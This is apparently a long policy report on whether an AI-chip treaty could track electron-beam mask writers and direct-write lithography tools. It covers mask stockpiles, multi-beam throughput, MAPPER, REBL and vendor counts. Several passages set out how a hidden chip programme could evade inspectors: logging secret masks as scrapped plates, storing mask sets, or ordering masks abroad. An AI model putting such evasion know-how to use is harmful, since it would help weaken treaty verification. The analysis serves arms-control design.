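In the largest fabs, masks wear out fast enough that mask orders do reflect production volume. A fab that ran 600,000 wafers a year of one design, with 20 EUV layers, would use up about 60 EUV masks a year on Chen's figures. If it had declared only 100,000 wafers, an inspector who saw the orders might ask why it was replacing masks so often. The method would work poorly for a small fab, where one set of masks could last for years. Ordinary fabs also order several copies of the same EUV mask so that they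 can keep printing while one is being cleaned and checked, and inspectors could easily mistake these spares for replacements.

Counting scanners gives inspectors a much firmer limit on hidden production than counting mask writers does. In the round figures used earlier, one EUV scanner can process at most 60,000 wafers a year at 20 passes each, so inspectors know the most that a missing scanner could contribute. A missing writer has no comparable limit. It could supply masks and spare copies to one scanner or to ten, which might be enough to support a whole hidden programme.

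An undeclared writer is therefore a serious warning, but inspectors couldn't use it to work out how many chips the programme was making. A secret fab large enough for 3,500 wafers would also need its own scanners, and a missing EUV scanner would be just as serious a warning. Registering writers would mainly give inspectors a second chance to notice a programme that had hidden its scanners.

The programme might not need a missing writer. A shop with ten declared multi-beam writers could expose about 7,200 plates a year, so a secret set of 80 would take up about 1 percent of its capacity. At the 2020 pass rate for EUV masks, around 650 of the 7,200 would fail. A dishonest manager could record the 80 secret masks as failures, and inspectors would have to count the scrapped plates to detect this. The registry would still correctly list all ten writers at their declared address. To find the secret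 set, inspectors would need records of individual jobs, which mask shops guard closely because the records contain customers' designs.

### Stored and imported masks

A mask keeps working whatever happens to the machine that wrote it. A government that expected to join a treaty could order an extra set of masks for a good AI chip and put it in storage. If its scanners later went undetected, it could print the chip for years without using a mask writer again.

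A set of masks takes little room to store. A standard plate is about 6 millimetres thick and weighs roughly a third of a kilogram, so 80 of them weigh less than 30 kilograms without their cases. A set also costs little compared with a fab. In 2016 Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, estimated that a set cost $2 million at 28 nm and $8 million to $10 million at 7 nm, according to lecture slides by Baas at the University of California, Davis. EUV masks cost about six times as much as optical ones, according to Levinson, but even a set of those would be unlikely to deter a government already paying for a secret fab.

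EUV masks need some care in storage. *Open issues in mask technology as EUV enters high volume manufacturing* (2019) expected that fabs would have to recheck them based on both how long they had been stored and how many wafers they had printed. A fab with the right inspection equipment could deal with this inconvenience.

The larger drawback of relying on stored masks is that the programme couldn't correct a design error or move to a better chip without new ones. Engineers also correct each mask for a particular manufacturing process, so a set made for one fab may print badly in another with different scanners or resist. As the stored designs aged, the programme would be more likely to need new masks, and a registry of mask writers would become more useful. However, if the treaty was holding back everyone else's AI development, an old design might stay useful for longer than in an open market.

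Masks also routinely cross borders. Tom's Hardware reported that around 2023, the Japanese companies Toppan (whose mask business is now Tekscend) and Dai Nippon Printing and the American company Photronics were working at full capacity to meet demand from Chinese chip designers. Part of that demand came from the extra masks needed for a 7 nm DUV process at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Tekscend Photomask has eight factories around the world, and Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, describes plans for another in Singapore to supply customers in Southeast Asia and India.

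An undeclared fab could therefore use a mask writer in another country. If that country belonged to the treaty, the writer would be in the registry, but its entry would give the machine's location, not the destination of its masks. If the country was outside the treaty, inspectors might have no information about the writer. Controls on masks could cover some of this gap, but customs officers would have to find small plates among the many that are already traded legally.

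DUV masks would probably be easier to smuggle than EUV masks. Wang (2026) reports in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says* that chipmakers are keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house while sending more conventional work to outside suppliers. In 2024, Hayashi said that Dai Nippon Printing had made EUV masks for research but not yet for production. A foreign customer with no known EUV scanner would attract attention if it ordered a full set of EUV masks from one of the few shops that can make them. An order for DUV masks would not stand out, so the writer registry would be weakest against a hidden fab that used older scanners.

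### Templates for nanoimprint

Electron beams also write the master templates for nanoimprint, which prints a pattern by pressing a mould into soft resist. The process doesn't project an image, so it needs no scanner. A chip plant that relied on nanoimprint for its finest layers could have few or no machines in a scanner-only registry, but it would still need someone to write the templates.

Some mask makers already make nanoimprint templates. Hayashi said that Dai Nippon Printing had used its multi-beam writer for nanoimprint as well as for research on EUV masks. The writer's registry entry would be the same for either use, so inspectors would need to see its jobs to know which product it was making. A template's features have to be finer than a mask's, because the template's pattern is the same size as the final pattern, while a scanner shrinks the image of a mask.

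The commercial nanoimprint lines that mask makers have announced so far are not aimed at AI chips. EV Group's *Tekscend Photomask Japan Launches its new Nanoimprint Lithography line (NIL) Capabilities* describes a service for optical parts such as those in augmented-reality displays. To make processors by nanoimprint, a plant would have to align dozens of layers and keep particles out of a mould that touches every wafer. If it solved those problems, it could press working copies of the mould from one master template, so a short job on a single mask writer could supply many printing machines.

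## Could multi-beam tools pattern wafers without masks?

Mask shops already own machines that draw fine patterns with hundreds of thousands of electron beams. If one of these machines could expose wafers fast enough, a fab could make chips without masks or scanners, and inspectors who tracked only scanners would miss it. Several companies have also built tools for writing directly on wafers, although none makes advanced processors in volume. How close either kind of tool comes to replacing scanners depends mostly on the beams' total current and how fine a pattern they can draw at that current.

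### How a multi-beam mask writer works

*Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner, 2013) explains the design that mask shops now use. All three authors worked at IMS Nanofabrication, the Austrian company that was developing the machine, so the performance figures come from the manufacturer.

The machine has a single electron source. Lenses spread its electrons into an even beam about 25 millimetres across. A plate with 512 rows of 512 square holes, each 4 micrometres wide, turns this beam into 262,144 thin ones.

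Each beam then passes through its own opening in a chip, next to a pair of tiny electrodes. If a circuit on the chip puts a voltage across the electrodes, the beam bends slightly; otherwise it continues straight. Below the chip, more lenses raise the beams' energy tenfold, to 50,000 electronvolts, and shrink the array by a factor of 200. A 4-micrometre beam becomes 20 nanometres wide, and the array becomes a square 82 micrometres on a side. A plate near the bottom blocks the bent beams, so only the straight ones reach the resist.

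The mask lies on a stage that moves at constant speed beneath the array. As the stage moves, the chip switches the beams on and off to fill in a stripe 82 micrometres wide, and then the machine starts on the next. The pattern on a full-size mask is 104 millimetres across, so writing it takes nearly 1,300 stripes.

Up to 16 beams contribute in turn to each spot. The machine can work with as many as 100 broken beams, provided they are scattered across the array, because the others supply most of the missing dose. Overlapping beams also let the machine place the edge of a line with a precision much finer than the width of a beam. Slightly raising or lowering the dose at the spots along the edge moves it by a fraction of a nanometre. The IMS team tested this with 50-nanometre lines, varying the distance from one line to the next in steps of 0.1 nanometres. The measured distances matched the design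 to within 0.3 nanometres at three standard deviations.

In *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing*, Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026) say that IMS now sells a version with 590,000 beams. They claim it writes EUV masks for the 2 nm generation more than ten times as fast as a shaped-beam writer.

NuFlare, a Japanese company, sells a rival machine with a similar design. *Recent progress of multi-beam mask writer MBM-3000* (Aibara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine with twice as many beams as before, each 12 nanometres wide, and a current density of 3.6 amperes per square centimetre. It takes 10.5 hours to write a mask at a dose of 200 microcoulombs per square centimetre. *Recent advancement and future plans on electron multi-beam mask writers* (Yasuda, Motosugi and colleagues, 2024) reports that tests at several customers' sites confirmed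 the gains in accuracy and speed, though this is also NuFlare's own account. NuFlare has since released the MBM-4000 for the A14 generation, which follows 2 nm, according to *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (PR Times, 2026).

If a multi-beam writer needs about ten hours for an advanced EUV mask and IMS's comparison is right, a shaped-beam writer would need more than four days. A secret programme with only a shaped-beam writer would therefore take about three months to write 20 such masks.

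### How long would a wafer take?

The MBM-3000's published figures give a square beam 12 nanometres wide and a current density of 3.6 amperes per square centimetre, so each beam carries about 5 trillionths of an ampere. If its doubled beam count is twice 262,144, the machine has about 524,000 beams and a total current of 2.72 microamperes. That is 27 times the current assumed for the research electron-beam system.

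Dose times area, divided by current, gives the writing time. For one layer on a 300 mm wafer, at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre,

*t* = (100 × 10⁻⁶ × 707) / (2.72 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 26,000 seconds

or about 7.2 hours. The calculation uses the wafer's whole area, even if the pattern covers only half of it, because the array passes over every part and spends the same time there whether its beams are on or off. A research system can skip the blank areas.

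Using a similar calculation, Platzgummer and colleagues concluded that a commercial direct-write tool would need a current of more than 2 milliamperes to expose 100 wafers an hour. That is over 700 times the MBM-3000's current, so the MBM-3000 would again need about seven hours per wafer.

A real machine would probably be slower, because current isn't its only limit. A scanner's full field of 26 by 33 millimetres corresponds to 104 by 132 millimetres on the mask, or 137 square centimetres. With 2.72 microamperes and a dose of 200 microcoulombs per square centimetre, exposing that area would take 2.8 hours, but NuFlare gives 10.5 hours. If that figure is for a full field, the machine takes nearly four times as long as the current alone would require. Some of the extra time presumably goes on turning the stage around and sending pattern data to the beams. With the same slowdown, a layer on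 a wafer would take about 27 hours instead of 7.2.

Even a small production line would therefore need many machines. Ten layers on 1,000 wafers a month make 10,000 exposures, or 72,000 hours of writing at 7.2 hours each. A machine running nonstop can write for about 730 hours a month, so the line would need about 100 machines. At 27 hours per layer, it would need about 370. As with research systems, the makers would notice such an order, and the line would still process only a fiftieth as many wafers as the ten-scanner fab in the earlier example.

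Even a single machine could matter if the treaty sets a very low limit. At 7.2 hours per layer, one writer could expose ten layers on about 120 wafers a year, compared with nine wafers for the research system. At 29 working chips per wafer, the yield assumed earlier for a good fab, those 120 wafers would hold about 3,500 chips, but scanners would have to print all the other layers. A programme with no scanners might have to write around 80 layers with the beams. One machine would then finish about 15 wafers a year, or four at the slower speed. Four wafers could still hold more than 100 working chips, several times the 16 H100s that the strictest proposal would allow outside monitored facilities.

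These figures assume that an adapted mask writer could draw the layers of an AI chip accurately enough for 42 percent of the dies to work, which is a much bigger assumption than the assumed writing time.

### Why a mask writer can't simply take wafers

The scanner shrinks the mask pattern fourfold, so a 13-nanometre feature on the wafer starts as a 52-nanometre feature on the mask. A 12-nanometre beam can draw the mask feature comfortably, with several steps across its width. When writing directly on a wafer, it would have to draw a feature about as wide as the beam itself. The scanner also shrinks the mask writer's placement errors fourfold, whereas in direct writing the full error transfers to the chip.

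IMS's early machine drew repeating lines as narrow as 24 nanometres with its 20-nanometre beams. Platzgummer and colleagues expected 10-nanometre beams to draw 12-nanometre lines, and they planned beams of 8 or 5 nanometres for features below 10 nanometres. Smaller holes in the plate make smaller beams, but they let fewer electrons through. If the MBM-3000's beams shrank from 12 to 5 nanometres at the same current density, their total current would fall to about a sixth. The 7.2-hour exposure would then take 41 hours unless the maker found a brighter source or added more beams.

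Fine features need a higher dose, which would slow the machine further. Even the original 12-nanometre beams would take more than 19 hours per layer at the 270 microcoulombs per square centimetre estimated earlier for 15-nanometre features.

The stage is a more ordinary engineering problem. It is built for mask plates, which are half as wide as a 300 mm wafer, so the maker would have to supply a larger stage, a larger vacuum chamber and a different loading system. Multi-beam tools can pattern silicon, since the IMS team exposed test patterns on 150 mm wafers with its early machine. A programme might try to use wafers of that size, but factories for advanced chips have etching, deposition and polishing machines built for 300 mm wafers, and each smaller wafer would have only a quarter of the area.

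Alignment is harder to add. A mask writer usually starts with a blank plate, so it has to place shapes accurately relative to one another but rarely has to match an existing pattern. A wafer arrives with earlier layers on it, which heating, etching and new films have slightly stretched or bent. For every layer, the tool has to find alignment marks on the wafer, measure the distortion and adjust the new pattern to fit.

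An owner would therefore struggle to convert a mask writer without the maker's help. A government that controlled the maker, or had hired enough of its engineers, would have a better chance, but it would be developing a new machine around the old beam column. Engineers have tried to build multi-beam machines designed specifically for wafers, and their results show the difficulty better than the mask writer's specifications do.

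### MAPPER came closest

In most electron-beam columns, all the electrons pass through the same narrow region, where they repel one another most strongly. MAPPER, a Dutch company, avoided this by giving each beam its own tiny lenses so that the beams never had to cross.

MAPPER's 2008 design had 13,000 beams and was meant to pattern more than ten wafers an hour with lines 45 nanometres wide. Slot and colleagues calculated that 15 wafers an hour would take 150 microamperes, spread across beams of 12 nanoamperes each. They chose an unusually low voltage of 5,000 volts to limit heating, because a warm wafer expands and MAPPER could allow an overlay error of only 8 nanometres. At 150 microamperes, the beams would deliver 0.75 watts to the wafer, compared with 15 watts at 100,000 volts.

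Supplying the pattern was nearly as difficult as supplying the electrons. MAPPER wanted to divide each 45-nanometre square into 400 pixels to control the edges of the lines. The tool then had to write 1.7 × 10¹⁴ pixels per full field in 1.7 seconds, so each beam needed 7.6 billion on-off instructions a second. The designers sent these instructions as flashes of light, with a separate signal and detector for each beam.

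A 110-beam demonstrator worked well enough to support the idea, although it wrote on small pieces of silicon and did not scan a wafer. Of the 99 beams that reached the target, 72 drew recognisable 45-nanometre lines. Most of the others were out of focus, and two had broken optical fibres. In a second test with 40-nanometre lines, the average width varied little from beam to beam, but the width along each line varied by 7 nanometres, more than the 4 nanometres MAPPER wanted. The likely cause was that the beam spots measured 45 nanometres instead of the planned 31.

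By 2013 the company had a more ambitious plan. Platzgummer and colleagues describe 13,200 miniature columns, each with 49 beams, and a total current of about 170 microamperes per tool. Ten tools side by side would expose 100 wafers an hour.

MAPPER's first product, the FLX-1200, had 65,000 beams, a tenth as many as that design. The company installed it at CEA-Leti, a research institute in Grenoble, France. Wieland, Pradelles and colleagues (2019), in *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200*, give its speed as one 300 mm wafer an hour and its finest process as 28 nm, which is several generations behind today's AI chips. They measured 60 nm lines at 824 places on a wafer and found that the widths varied by 8 nm.

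MAPPER's tests with CEA-Leti are the best evidence for any direct-write production tool, because the machine was running outside MAPPER's building and the institute took part. They were not an independent evaluation, since the two were developing applications for the tool together. The test wafers were patterned only in fields of 5 by 5 millimetres, much smaller than an AI processor. The partners reported overlay errors of about 25 nanometres, which would ruin a chip with 13-nanometre features.

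MAPPER had gone bankrupt by the time the results appeared. According to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet wellicht doorstart* (2018), a Dutch trade report, the company ran out of cash in December 2018 after struggling for years to raise money. Its accountant had warned every year that it might not survive, and the government finally demanded repayment of its loans. The company employed about 270 people. A month later, ASML agreed to buy MAPPER's intellectual property and planned to offer its research and assembly staff jobs on ASML's own projects (ASML, 2019).

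MAPPER's bankruptcy is only weak evidence that the technology couldn't work. A commercial chipmaker had little reason to buy a machine that exposed one wafer an hour when scanners exposed hundreds. A government that wanted secret chips might accept the slow speed and wouldn't need to satisfy investors. But it would also have to advance the technology from 28 nm to a modern process, which MAPPER hadn't done after more than a decade of work.

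### KLA's REBL

The American company KLA-Tencor, now KLA, attempted something similar with reflective electron-beam lithography, or REBL. Its machine directed electrons at a chip with more than a million cells, each of which could reflect electrons towards the wafer or absorb them. The US military research agency DARPA shared the cost.

In *REBL*, Petric, Bevis and colleagues write that the target under the DARPA contract was five to seven wafers an hour with 45-nanometre lines. They add that a commercially viable machine would have to reach 16 nanometres in high-volume production. Platzgummer and colleagues describe later plans in which 36 columns would expose six wafers at once, and several tools together would reach 100 wafers an hour.

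The results fell well short of this. A late progress report, *Reflective electron-beam lithography*, describes test patterns from TSMC, printed on silicon wafers at a resolution of 45 nanometres. It uses simulations and experiments to argue that the system could meet its performance targets. The test patterns don't show whether the machine could have kept dozens of columns working together at full speed.

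Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-beam Sees The Light* then reported that, according to several sources, KLA-Tencor was leaving direct write to focus on inspection and measurement machines. The company declined to comment, so its reasons are uncertain. The same article predicted rapid growth in multi-beam mask writing. IMS had concentrated on masks because a current of 1 microampere was enough to write an advanced mask in ten hours, while commercial wafer writing needed about 2,000 microamperes.

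### What companies offer now

Multibeam's direct-write tools have a single beam in each column. The Taiwanese university mentioned earlier has ordered one of these tools. LaPedus reports that the 2026 model, the MBX, can have about 18 columns and accepts wafers up to 300 mm. It draws features down to about 30 nanometres, compared with 80 for the previous model, which was limited to 200 mm wafers. Multibeam claims ten times the productivity of a single-beam system.

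Even if that claim is accurate, the MBX would be slow for making processors. At ten times the speed of the research system in the round-number example, it would take about ten hours per layer. Multibeam's *MBX-300* describes the tool's throughput as "production-relevant" but doesn't give a figure in wafers per hour. The company aims the machine at uses such as optical components, quantum devices and the connections between finished chips in a package. Its president, Ken Macwilliams, told LaPedus that these applications don't need EUV. Burn Lin, a former TSMC executive who is now a professor at the university, named much the same uses.

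SecureFoundry (2025), a company in Texas, claims a faster tool, with 65,000 beams, that fully patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area, so patterning one at that rate would take two and a quarter hours. The company says the tool is for processes between 22 and 65 nm and lets AI chip designers try several variations of a design on one wafer.

SecureFoundry says the architecture was "originally pioneered in Europe", and the tool has the same number of beams as MAPPER's FLX-1200. The company hasn't confirmed a connection, but the similarity makes the claimed speed more plausible, because MAPPER and CEA-Leti reported a higher speed. The announcement doesn't give the dose, line width or overlay error, any of which could change the significance of the claimed 15 minutes. No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of the tool.

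China's Xizhi has attracted more political attention than either. Officials claimed a line width of 8 nanometres and a precision of 0.6 nanometres, and Chinese media presented the machine as a way around export controls and ASML's scanners. CSIS didn't test Xizhi but expects it to have little commercial success. The machine draws with a single focused beam, so the output limits for research systems apply to it however fine its lines are.

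The table compares how many tools each technology would need to expose ten layers on 1,000 wafers a month, if the tools never stopped.

| Tool | Where the speed comes from | Finest features or process | Hours per layer | Tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuFlare MBM-3000 | Beam current alone | 12 nm beams | 7.2 | 99 |
| NuFlare MBM-3000 | Published mask-writing time, scaled to a wafer | 12 nm beams | 27 | 370 |
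| Multibeam MBX | Company's tenfold claim, applied to the research system | About 30 nm | 10 | 134 |
| SecureFoundry | Company claim, scaled to a 300 mm wafer | 22 nm process | 2.25 | 31 |
| MAPPER FLX-1200 | Reported by MAPPER and CEA-Leti | 28 nm process | 1 | 14 |
| KLA REBL | DARPA target | 45 nm | 0.14–0.2 | 2–3 |

The fastest tools in the table also draw the coarsest patterns. Slowing them down to draw finer features would remove much of their advantage. None of the speeds comes from a test on a modern AI processor.

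### What would make direct write matter for AI chips

Patterning wafers without masks would first require far more beam current on the wafer. The earlier estimate for a hidden programme was 3,500 wafers, enough to match a leading data centre of 2024. Exposing ten layers on that many wafers in a year, at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, would take about 80 microamperes around the clock. A programme with no scanners would have to write 80 layers this way, which would take about 630 microamperes. The MBM-3000 supplies less than 3 microamperes, but MAPPER planned a single tool that would supply 170.

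Adding beams to a mask writer's column wouldn't be enough to reach the commercial target, because all the electrons still have to pass through the same lenses and repel one another. Platzgummer and colleagues proposed shrinking the column so that 50 to 100 of them fit above a single wafer, which would give around 200 microamperes per tool, and grouping 10 to 20 tools to reach the target. They considered this technically possible but a great challenge, and said it would also need large investments in handling the data.

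Heating would also be a problem. Two milliamperes at a mask writer's 50,000 volts would deliver 100 watts, or 5 watts per wafer across a group of 20 tools. That is several times what MAPPER had planned for. A lower voltage reduces the heating, but slower electrons scatter more easily in the resist and are more sensitive to stray electric fields, so fine lines become harder to draw.

The second requirement is to keep that current while drawing much finer features. Features of 15 nanometres would need nine times the dose, so the current that MAPPER planned for 15 wafers an hour would expose fewer than two. If the designers kept 400 pixels per feature, 13-nanometre features would also take 12 times as much data per wafer as 45-nanometre ones. A tool that exposed one or two wafers an hour at this resolution would fail commercially, but running all year it could write ten layers on roughly 1,000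 wafers. The drafters of an AI treaty would therefore have to take it more seriously than a chipmaker would.

A smaller advance would matter if the programme had some scanners. Multibeam once proposed printing long, regular lines with a scanner and using electron beams only to cut them into circuits. The cuts cover about 5 percent of the wafer, according to Platzgummer and colleagues, so a tool that can skip blank areas would need to expose only that part. An undeclared fab could use this method to avoid ordering many of its most difficult masks and to change its designs without a mask shop. It would still need the scanner, which would be in the registry, and it would have to align the beams with the scanner's lines to within a few nanometres.

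The number of beams is a poor guide to whether a tool could pattern wafers without masks. The MBM-3000 has about 524,000 beams and would take most of a working day to write one layer, while the FLX-1200 had 65,000 and took about an hour. A description of a dangerous direct-write tool would have to start from its ability to hold and align 300 mm wafers and the total current it can put on them at a given feature size. Mask writers can't hold and align these wafers, and they deliver little current. If a maker began fitting wafer stages to multi-beam columns, or shipped a tool with dozens of columns and 20-nanometre resolution, the estimates for today's machines would no longer apply.

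## How many electron-beam tools exist, who holds them and which are already tracked?

Mask shops probably have 300 to 700 electron-beam mask writers, and universities, institutes and companies probably have 300 to 3,000 research electron-beam systems. There seems to be no public census of either, so both ranges are based on scattered orders, an industry survey and some guesswork. The range for research systems is wider mainly because a laboratory can turn an ordinary electron microscope into a writer.

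Governments already know about some of these tools, because exporters often need a licence to sell the more precise ones abroad. Licence records would help a treaty body start a registry, but they leave out many sales and rarely show where a tool is now.

### The makers

Most of the established makers are in Japan, Germany and Austria.

| Maker | Country | Electron-beam tools |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Nanofabrication | Austria | Multi-beam mask writers |
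| NuFlare | Japan | Multi-beam and shaped-beam mask writers |
| JEOL | Japan | Platforms for IMS's writers, its own single-beam mask writers, research systems |
| Elionix | Japan | Research systems |
| Raith | Germany | Research systems |
| Vistec | Germany | Shaped-beam tools for masks and direct write |
| Multibeam | United States | Direct-write tools with several columns |
| SecureFoundry | United States | A direct-write tool with 65,000 beams, by its own account |
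| Zhejiang University | China | The Xizhi research system |

JEOL and IMS jointly make a multi-beam mask writer. According to Asia Electronics Industry's *Multi-Beam Mask Writer Cuts Tact Time of IC Process*, JEOL builds the stage and the mask-handling equipment, while IMS supplies the electron beam. Adding JEOL's sales to IMS's would therefore count the same mask writers twice.

Only two suppliers sell multi-beam mask writers, IMS (with JEOL) and NuFlare. MarketPublishers' *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Market Growth 2024-2030* gives IMS more than 75 percent of the market. Market-research firms seldom explain how they calculate such shares, so the figure is only a rough guide. With so few sellers, a treaty body could ask each for a list of deliveries and compare it with what the mask shops declare.

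### Multi-beam mask writers

Asia Electronics Industry reported that JEOL received orders for 14 multi-beam writers in 2020 and expected 18 in 2021. JEOL was also opening a second factory and aimed to produce more than 20 writers a year across the two.

IMS Nanofabrication probably sold few writers in the earlier years. It dates its first commercial-type machine to 2014, followed by two test versions for members of a consortium that included Intel, TSMC, Dai Nippon Printing and Photronics. Regular production began in 2016. If IMS then sold three to seven writers a year, it had delivered 15 to 31 by the end of 2019, including the first three.

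Orders after 2021 are harder to estimate because demand weakened. Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q4 2026 earnings summary*, which covers results published in May 2026, describes a slow recovery in the market for multi-beam writers and a flat year ahead. Revenue at JEOL's industrial equipment business, which includes all its electron-beam writers, fell 14.8 percent to 48.1 billion yen in the year to March 2026, according to the company-data site Envalith. Envalith attributes the fall to the delayed recovery in multi-beam demand.

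The revenue of 48.1 billion yen puts a rough upper limit on how many multi-beam writers JEOL sold. At an assumed 3 billion yen for JEOL's part of each writer, it would equal 16 writers. JEOL also sold other mask writers, research systems, metal 3D printers and power supplies, so the actual number may be closer to eight. The estimate below uses eight a year as the low figure for 2022 to 2026 and JEOL's production target of 20 as the high one.

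| Writers | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS and JEOL, to 2019 | 15 | 31 | Three early machines, then three to seven a year |
| IMS and JEOL, 2020–2021 | 32 | 32 | JEOL's orders and forecast |
| IMS and JEOL, 2022–2026 | 40 | 100 | Eight to 20 a year |
| NuFlare | 3 | 54 | A few machines, or a quarter of the total |
| All multi-beam writers | 90 | 217 | |

The high figure for NuFlare is generous because it assumes the company has sold a quarter of all the writers ever made, even though it entered the market years after IMS. The table also counts orders, so some machines may not have been delivered yet.

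Mask output provides another check. At 12.14 hours per mask, 217 writers could produce about 156,000 masks a year, nearly as many as the mask makers' 2019 survey reported for shaped-beam writers. Multi-beam writers may have taken over that much work since then, but mask shops still buy shaped-beam machines, so the true number of writers is more likely near the middle of the range than the top.

Large chipmakers and the biggest merchant mask shops hold most multi-beam mask writers. Tekscend Photomask (2024) announced in November 2024 that what it called Europe's first had been installed at the Advanced Mask Technology Center in Dresden. If the claim is right, no mask shop in Europe had one for eight years after production began. Inspectors would therefore find most of these machines at a few dozen sites, mainly in East Asia and the United States.

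### Shaped-beam writers

The mask makers' survey gives a better starting point for shaped-beam writers than any maker's sales. On its 2019 figures, shaped-beam writers made about 180,000 masks a year, at an average of 8.64 hours each. The number of machines needed for that work is

*n* = *M* × *t* / (8,760 × *u*)

where *M* is the number of masks, *t* is the hours per mask, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and *u* is the share of the year a machine spends writing. With *u* equal to 1, the answer is 178 machines. No mask shop can run its writers without pauses for maintenance, calibration and loading. If the machines wrote for 80 percent of the year, the shops needed about 220, and at 50 percent they needed about 355.

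The survey probably missed some shops, especially in China, which would make the estimate too low. But many older mask tools are near the end of their lives, and counting machines that have since been retired would make it too high. A range of 200 to 500 machines allows for both errors. If the survey overstated the average writing time by a quarter, the estimated number of machines would also be a quarter too high.

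Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q3 2025 earnings summary* reports strong demand for JEOL's single-beam mask writers, especially in China, while multi-beam sales were weak. A registry that listed only multi-beam writers would leave out the type that JEOL's Chinese customers were most eager to buy.

### Direct-write tools outside the laboratory

Some factories already draw patterns directly on wafers, though they don't make AI processors. Vistec (2026) claims a "double-digit number" of installations, which could mean 10 to 99 machines, at compound-semiconductor foundries. These foundries make lasers, radio chips and similar devices from materials other than silicon. Vistec also installed a 200 mm system last year at the Taiwan Semiconductor Research Institute, a public laboratory, and is now installing one there for 300 mm wafers.

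The Vistec model at the University of Tokyo can both make masks and write on wafers, so a buyer's stated purpose isn't enough to classify the tool.

JEOL seems to have a similar market for its spot-beam systems, the fine single-beam machines that laboratories usually buy for research. Envalith describes growing demand for these systems, including for mass production, from manufacturers of lasers for the optical links between computers in AI data centres. These lasers have much simpler patterns than a processor. An inspector who found a research-type machine in a factory would need to know what the factory made before drawing any conclusion.

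Tools with many columns are still rare. Multibeam says its existing customers include SkyWater Technology, an American chipmaker, and that it plans to ship National Tsing Hua University's system in 2027 (Multibeam, 2026). The world may have fewer than ten such tools, including SecureFoundry's machine and any that survive from MAPPER. Perhaps 15 to 150 direct-write tools, most of them with one beam, are in production use, including Vistec's factory installations and an unknown number of JEOL systems.

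### Research systems and converted microscopes

The most practical way to estimate the number of research systems is to start with laboratories. If 300 to 1,000 institutions worldwide have a cleanroom with a dedicated electron-beam system, and each has one to three systems, the total is between 300 and 3,000. Both assumptions are guesses, although examples are easy to find. In the United States alone, Purdue, Pittsburgh, Minnesota and Wisconsin each have at least one system.

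A second method is to estimate the number from sales. If five makers each sold between five and 30 systems a year and each system lasted 20 years, laboratories would have between 500 and 3,000. This doesn't narrow the range much, and the lifetime is uncertain because universities often keep a working machine long after its maker has replaced the model. The makers must know how many systems they have sold and which ones they still service, so a treaty body could get a far better estimate by asking them.

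Even complete sales records would miss microscopes that laboratories have converted to write patterns. A scanning electron microscope already has an electron source, lenses and coils that sweep the beam across a sample to form an image. To convert one, a laboratory adds a pattern generator, which consists of electronics and software that take control of the coils and steer the beam along the shapes in a design file. The laboratory usually also adds a beam blanker, which switches the beam off between shapes. The converted microscope can then expose resist.

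*Training and Maintenance of the Scanning Electron Microscope-Based Electron Beam Lithography System* (Han and Zhu, 2025) discusses one of these combined systems, which Soochow University in China uses for teaching and research. Such a system often lacks the accurate stage of a dedicated writer, so it works best on small patterns. A student can make an experimental transistor with it in the morning, and a biologist can photograph cells with it in the afternoon.

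The number of converted microscopes could easily match the number of dedicated systems. For example, if universities had 20,000 scanning electron microscopes and 5 percent had pattern generators, that would add 1,000 writers. The count would also change without anyone buying or selling a microscope, because a laboratory can add a pattern generator years after buying a microscope, move it to another one or unplug it. A registry would need a rule on whether to list microscopes, pattern generators or working combinations of the two.

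Research systems and mask writers also overlap. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* describes a machine that accepts wafers up to 200 mm and mask plates up to 7 inches, which is larger than the standard size. At 100 nanoamperes and a dose of 300 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a research system would need about 57 hours of beam time to cover half of a full mask field. The finest features would be 80 to 100 nanometres wide on the mask, or 20 to 25 on the wafer. Placing every shape accurately across the whole plate would be harder, but a university machine can make at least some masks that a fab could use.

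### What China has

The best-known Chinese system is Xizhi, which Zhejiang University developed at its quantum research institute in Hangzhou. It entered testing in August 2025, according to EHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025). EHangzhou, the city's website, also described it in *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025) as a 100,000-volt system already on sale. That voltage is typical of good research systems. The announcements don't include the number sold.

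PhoneArena's *China introduces its first domestically made e-beam lithography machine* quotes a local newspaper, Hangzhou Daily, as saying that export controls had kept institutions including the University of Science and Technology of China and Zhejiang Lab from buying such tools. It also says that the domestic machine, Xizhi, costs less than imported ones. The restrictions may well have hurt those two institutions, but they haven't kept every Chinese university from owning a precise system, since the Shanghai machine has a beam no wider than 3 nanometres.

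Chinese mask shops still buy from abroad. JEOL's strong sales of single-beam mask writers in China suggest that domestic makers can't yet supply everything those shops want. Chinese-made machines may also be hard to count from outside, because domestic sales aren't reported to foreign governments, so the estimate for shaped-beam writers is probably least reliable for China.

### What export controls cover

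Most countries where these companies are based control exports of precise electron-beam tools. In the United States, the tools fall under entry 3B001 of the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that may need an export licence. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed separate tests for mask-making and direct-write tools in August 2026.

The entry covers mask-making tools that use electron beams, ion beams or lasers. A tool qualifies if its spot is smaller than 65 nanometres and its image placement (how close each shape lies to its intended position) is better than 17 nanometres. It also qualifies if its second-layer overlay error is below 23 nanometres, which matters for masks that need more than one patterned layer. A laser spot is usually wider than 65 nanometres, but a laser writer could still qualify through its overlay.

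A direct-write tool qualifies under the regulations if its electron beam is 15 nanometres or less, or if its overlay error is below 27 nanometres. The regulations measure placement and overlay errors as the average error plus three standard deviations.

Such tests are decades old. *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, a British control list from 1994, used a single set of limits for mask making and chip processing. The table shows how much the limits have tightened since.

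| Entry | Beam or feature size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994, both uses | Spot under 200 nm, or features under 1,000 nm | Or overlay better than ±200 nm |
| United States, 2026, mask making | Spot under 65 nm, with image placement under 17 nm | Or second-layer overlay under 23 nm |
| United States, 2026, direct write | Beam of 15 nm or less | Or overlay under 27 nm |

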